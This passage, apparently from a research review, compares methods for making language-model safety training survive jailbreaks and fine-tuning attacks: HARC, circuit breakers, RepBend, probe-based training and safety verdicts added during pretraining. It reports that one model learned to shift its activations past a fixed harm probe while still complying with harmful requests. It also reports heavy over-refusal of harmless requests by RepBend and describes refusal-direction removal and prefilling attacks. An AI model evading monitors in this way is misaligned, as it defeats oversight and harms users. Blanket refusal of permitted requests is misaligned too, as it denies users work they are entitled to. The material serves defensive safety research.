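Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target of 0.5. If a jailbreak leaves $p_{\text{harm}}$ at 0.4 and pushes $p_{\text{ref}}$ down to 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, most of it from the low $p_{\text{ref}}$. Similar terms apply while the model writes its answer, and a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests from changing much.

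The team compared HARC on Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training on the same refusals and with two methods that reshape activations more broadly. Circuit breakers push the activations for harmful content away from their values in the original model, and RepBend does something similar across more layers. The jailbreak column is a judge's average rating across four attacks, rescaled from 0 to 1. The last column is the number of harmful examples it took to undo the training.

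| Training | Jailbreak score | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful examples to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 10.9 | – |
| SFT on refusals | 0.16 | 23.9 | about 160 |
| HARC | 0.09 | 3.5 | about 160 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 | 11.3 | partly held to about 400 |
| RepBend | 0.08 | 87.8 | not undone |

HARC gave the best balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions, but under fine-tuning attacks it lost its advantage about as quickly as plain supervised training did. Chua and colleagues argue that this is because HARC changes activations only along a few directions, which leaves an attacker little to reverse, whereas circuit breakers alter the whole residual stream at the layers they target.

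The comparison gives this idea only weak support, though it is plausible. Nothing confined the supervised training to a few directions, and it had broad side effects: the model refused more than twice as many harmless requests and followed instructions less well. Yet its safety behavior collapsed about as fast as HARC's. If changing only a few directions were the main cause of fragility, the effects of supervised training should have lasted longer.

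Circuit breakers differed from HARC in breadth, but they also used different training data and far fewer training steps, and they work by disrupting harmful text instead of teaching refusals. We can learn nothing from RepBend's apparent durability, because a model that refuses nearly everything will also keep refusing harmful requests. The attack may also have been unusually hard on HARC, because the attack's harmful examples came from the material the team had used to compute HARC's directions. All of these results come from a single model.

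A better test would keep HARC's data and number of steps fixed, vary how many directions and layers the loss acts on, and compare versions that start out equally safe. Until someone runs it, the footprint explanation remains a guess. Training LoRA adapters instead of all weights can't by itself explain why some of the trained models here lasted longer, because all of them used adapters.

### Training against probes

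*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method whose training signal comes entirely from the model's own activations. A small classifier, called a probe, reads these activations and estimates whether the text the model is writing is harmful. The model writes its own answers, the probe scores each token, and a LoRA update pushes the activations toward the harmless side, with a KL penalty to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. This resembles online reinforcement learning with a reward model that takes very little compute.

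The team had to keep updating the probe during training. When they left it unchanged, the model learned to move its activations past the probe's boundary while still complying with harmful requests, much as a policy exploits a weak reward model. Updating the probe after every training step sharply reduced harmful compliance.

They started from a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed, so the new safety behavior had to come from their own training. This allows a fairly direct comparison of a cheap method with Meta's much more expensive alignment of the same model. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after each kind of tampering, for the original model and for a version trained against 16 probes. A different version of the judge scored the first row, so its starting scores differ slightly from those in the rows below.

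| Tampering | Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on partly or wholly harmful data | 0.11 → 0.82–0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66–0.76 |

Removing the refusal direction disabled Meta's version but had almost no effect on the probe-trained model, probably because that model hardly ever refused outright and so had little refusal to remove. Instead, it treated harmful requests as innocent ones, such as cooking questions, or wrote broken or empty text. It also resisted prefilling far better than Meta's model, with a score of 0.07 against 0.59.

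A short round of harmless fine-tuning undid all of this, while Meta's model, trained with the expensive method, barely changed. On tests that leave the weights alone, the cheap method had looked at least as good. No other comparison in this area shows so clearly that a model can start out safe and still lose that safety easily.

The team suggests that further training may have overridden the small LoRA update that held the safety behavior, but they didn't test this. They could test it by training the same model against the same probes while updating all its weights. There are at least two other possible explanations. Training on ordinary conversations teaches a model to answer the question it was asked, which directly opposes a habit of misreading questions. Also, the probe training started from a model with no refusals to fall back on, while Meta's version had been through a long alignment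 process with much more varied data.

The better-supported reading is that a brief, narrow round of safety training is easier to lose than a long and varied one. This result isn't evidence for full RLHF, since Meta's recipe for Llama 3 included DPO. Once the training data contained harmful examples, the ceiling effect set in and both models became unsafe, though the probe-trained one was somewhat less harmful.

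### Safety in pretraining

Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory suggests that safety behavior would last longer if a model learned it from much more data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this by moving part of the safety training into pretraining.

They first show why deleting harmful text isn't enough. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. In it, describing a drug's side effects is acceptable, but naming a drug that would cause a given harm is not. A small model that never saw a harmful statement could still work out the harmful answers from the acceptable ones. It gave harmful answers 31 percent of the time under prefilling and 43 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

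They instead have the model practice judging text. They split the pretraining documents into short passages and used a small safety classifier to add a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the rest of the text, and later supervised training uses the same format. The finished model therefore checks its own answer as it writes and stops if the answer turns harmful. In the artificial world, this lowered the two rates to 8 and 2 percent without reducing accuracy.

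They then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text. These are its attack success rates after fine-tuning, with and without two safeguards that a company could apply on its own service.

| Later training | With both measures (%) | With neither (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 20.8 |
| Harmful | 7.0 | 79.5 |

One measure mixes about 30 examples from the model's original supervised training into the customer's data. The other changes the prompt format so that every answer must begin with a safety verdict. A model with ordinary pretraining and safety training exceeded 75 percent after the same harmful fine-tuning, even with 30 of its own examples mixed in, though it had no safety verdicts for the second measure to elicit.

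To see what pretraining added, Li and colleagues trained another model that learned to write verdicts only during supervised training. Both models stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. As harmful fine-tuning continued, the model that had learned to write verdicts late soon stopped, while the one that had practiced since pretraining kept writing them much longer. Because both models had learned the same behavior, this is some of the best evidence that how long and how widely a model practices a safety behavior affects how well it lasts.

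The advantage has limits. The comparison relied on the two protective measures, which people who download the weights can leave out. The more heavily practiced model also started out better at judging safety, catching 91 percent of unsafe answers instead of 80. Pretraining on 100 billion tokens is far beyond the budget of a team that can't afford full RLHF. Li and colleagues suggest that adding verdicts only to a later part of the pretraining text might keep much of the benefit at a lower cost, but they haven't tried it.
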